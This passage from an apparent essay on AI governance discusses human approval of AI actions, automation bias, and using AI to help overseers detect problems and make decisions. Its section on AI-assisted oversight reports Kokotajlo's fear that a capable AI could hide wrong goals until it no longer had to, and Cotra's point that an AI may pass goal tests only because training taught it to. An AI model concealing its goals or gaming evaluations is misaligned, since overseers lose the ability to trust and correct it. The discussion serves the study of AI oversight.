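A government can also require a person to approve certain actions before they take effect. This makes the AI wait for people, as in Luuk's simulations, instead of making people faster. The rule works only if there are enough people to check the actions. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 payments an hour and an official can properly check 20 in that time. Checking them all would take 50 officials. If only the largest 1% needed approval, one official could check each hour's 10 payments in half an hour.

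People may approve a machine's decisions without really checking them, especially when the machine is usually right. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen, even though human operators were in charge. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

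Competition also puts pressure on these rules. A bank that checks every trade loses business to one that doesn't, and an army that waits for a human decision may lose a battle to one that lets its weapons fire without one. Human approval is therefore most likely to last where the action is rare and hard to reverse, and where the law requires approval from every competitor. A bank employee can spend ten minutes reviewing a billion-dollar transfer, but bank staff can't do that for every card payment.

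### Using AI to speed up the overseers

AI can shorten the first stage of a response, noticing a problem, more than any other stage, because it often means reading more than people have time for. Suppose a company generates a million records a day, ten of which show serious misbehaviour. At a minute per record, reading them all would take more than 2,000 people. An AI that finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would leave about 1,009 records to read, or 17 hours of work, which three people could do in a day. The company would still miss one serious case a day, and finding it would mean reading through the other 999,000 records.

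AI can also help officials decide. In May 2025, the UK government reported that its tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation into themes and reached nearly the same results as officials. The government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of analysis a year. The time saved on a decision depends on how much of the work is reading and drafting. If that makes up 80% of a 60-day decision and AI does it ten times as fast, the decision takes about 17 days. If it makes up only 20%, and the rest is argument and negotiation, the decision takes about 49 days. AI doesn't shorten a statutory comment period, and it helps less with carrying out a decision that involves inspections, court orders or new equipment.

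Kokotajlo expects something similar for society as a whole. He says people will still think at their usual speed, but with assistants that think 100 times as fast, they will adapt at a pace somewhere between the two.

But the same tools can also add to the overseers' work. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal the net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. AI makes fake comments cheaper to produce and harder to recognise, so an agency may need AI just to handle comments as well as it did before.

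A more serious objection is that overseers would rely on AI systems that themselves need oversight. An AI that shares the faults of the AIs it monitors may miss the problems it should report. Kokotajlo fears that a capable AI with the wrong goals could hide them until it no longer had to. Cotra notes that an AI may do well on tests of its goals only because its training taught it to pass them. So the officials who most need AI's help would often be unable to check its answers.

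This objection is strong against letting an AI decide whether another AI is safe, but weaker against using AI for work that people can verify. An official can quickly confirm that a flagged message exists or that a quoted regulation says what the AI claims. Formalised mathematics is the best case, because a simple program can check a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. Few government decisions can be checked this way. Using systems from several developers would reduce the chance that they all miss the same fault, though models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same problems.

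Kokotajlo's hope for solving the safety problem also depends on AI. He doubts that people alone could solve it in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. He wants the extra time so that people can first make sure those AIs are trustworthy.

Of the three strategies, AI-assisted oversight is the easiest to sustain under competition, because it doesn't require anyone to hold back. A government that uses AI to catch cyberattacks sooner benefits whatever its rivals do. But developers have the best models months before anyone else, and regulators would usually have to buy their tools from the companies they regulate. A regulator using a months-old public model may be unable to keep up with a company using an unreleased one, so a regulator's access to the newest models may matter as much as the size of its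 staff.
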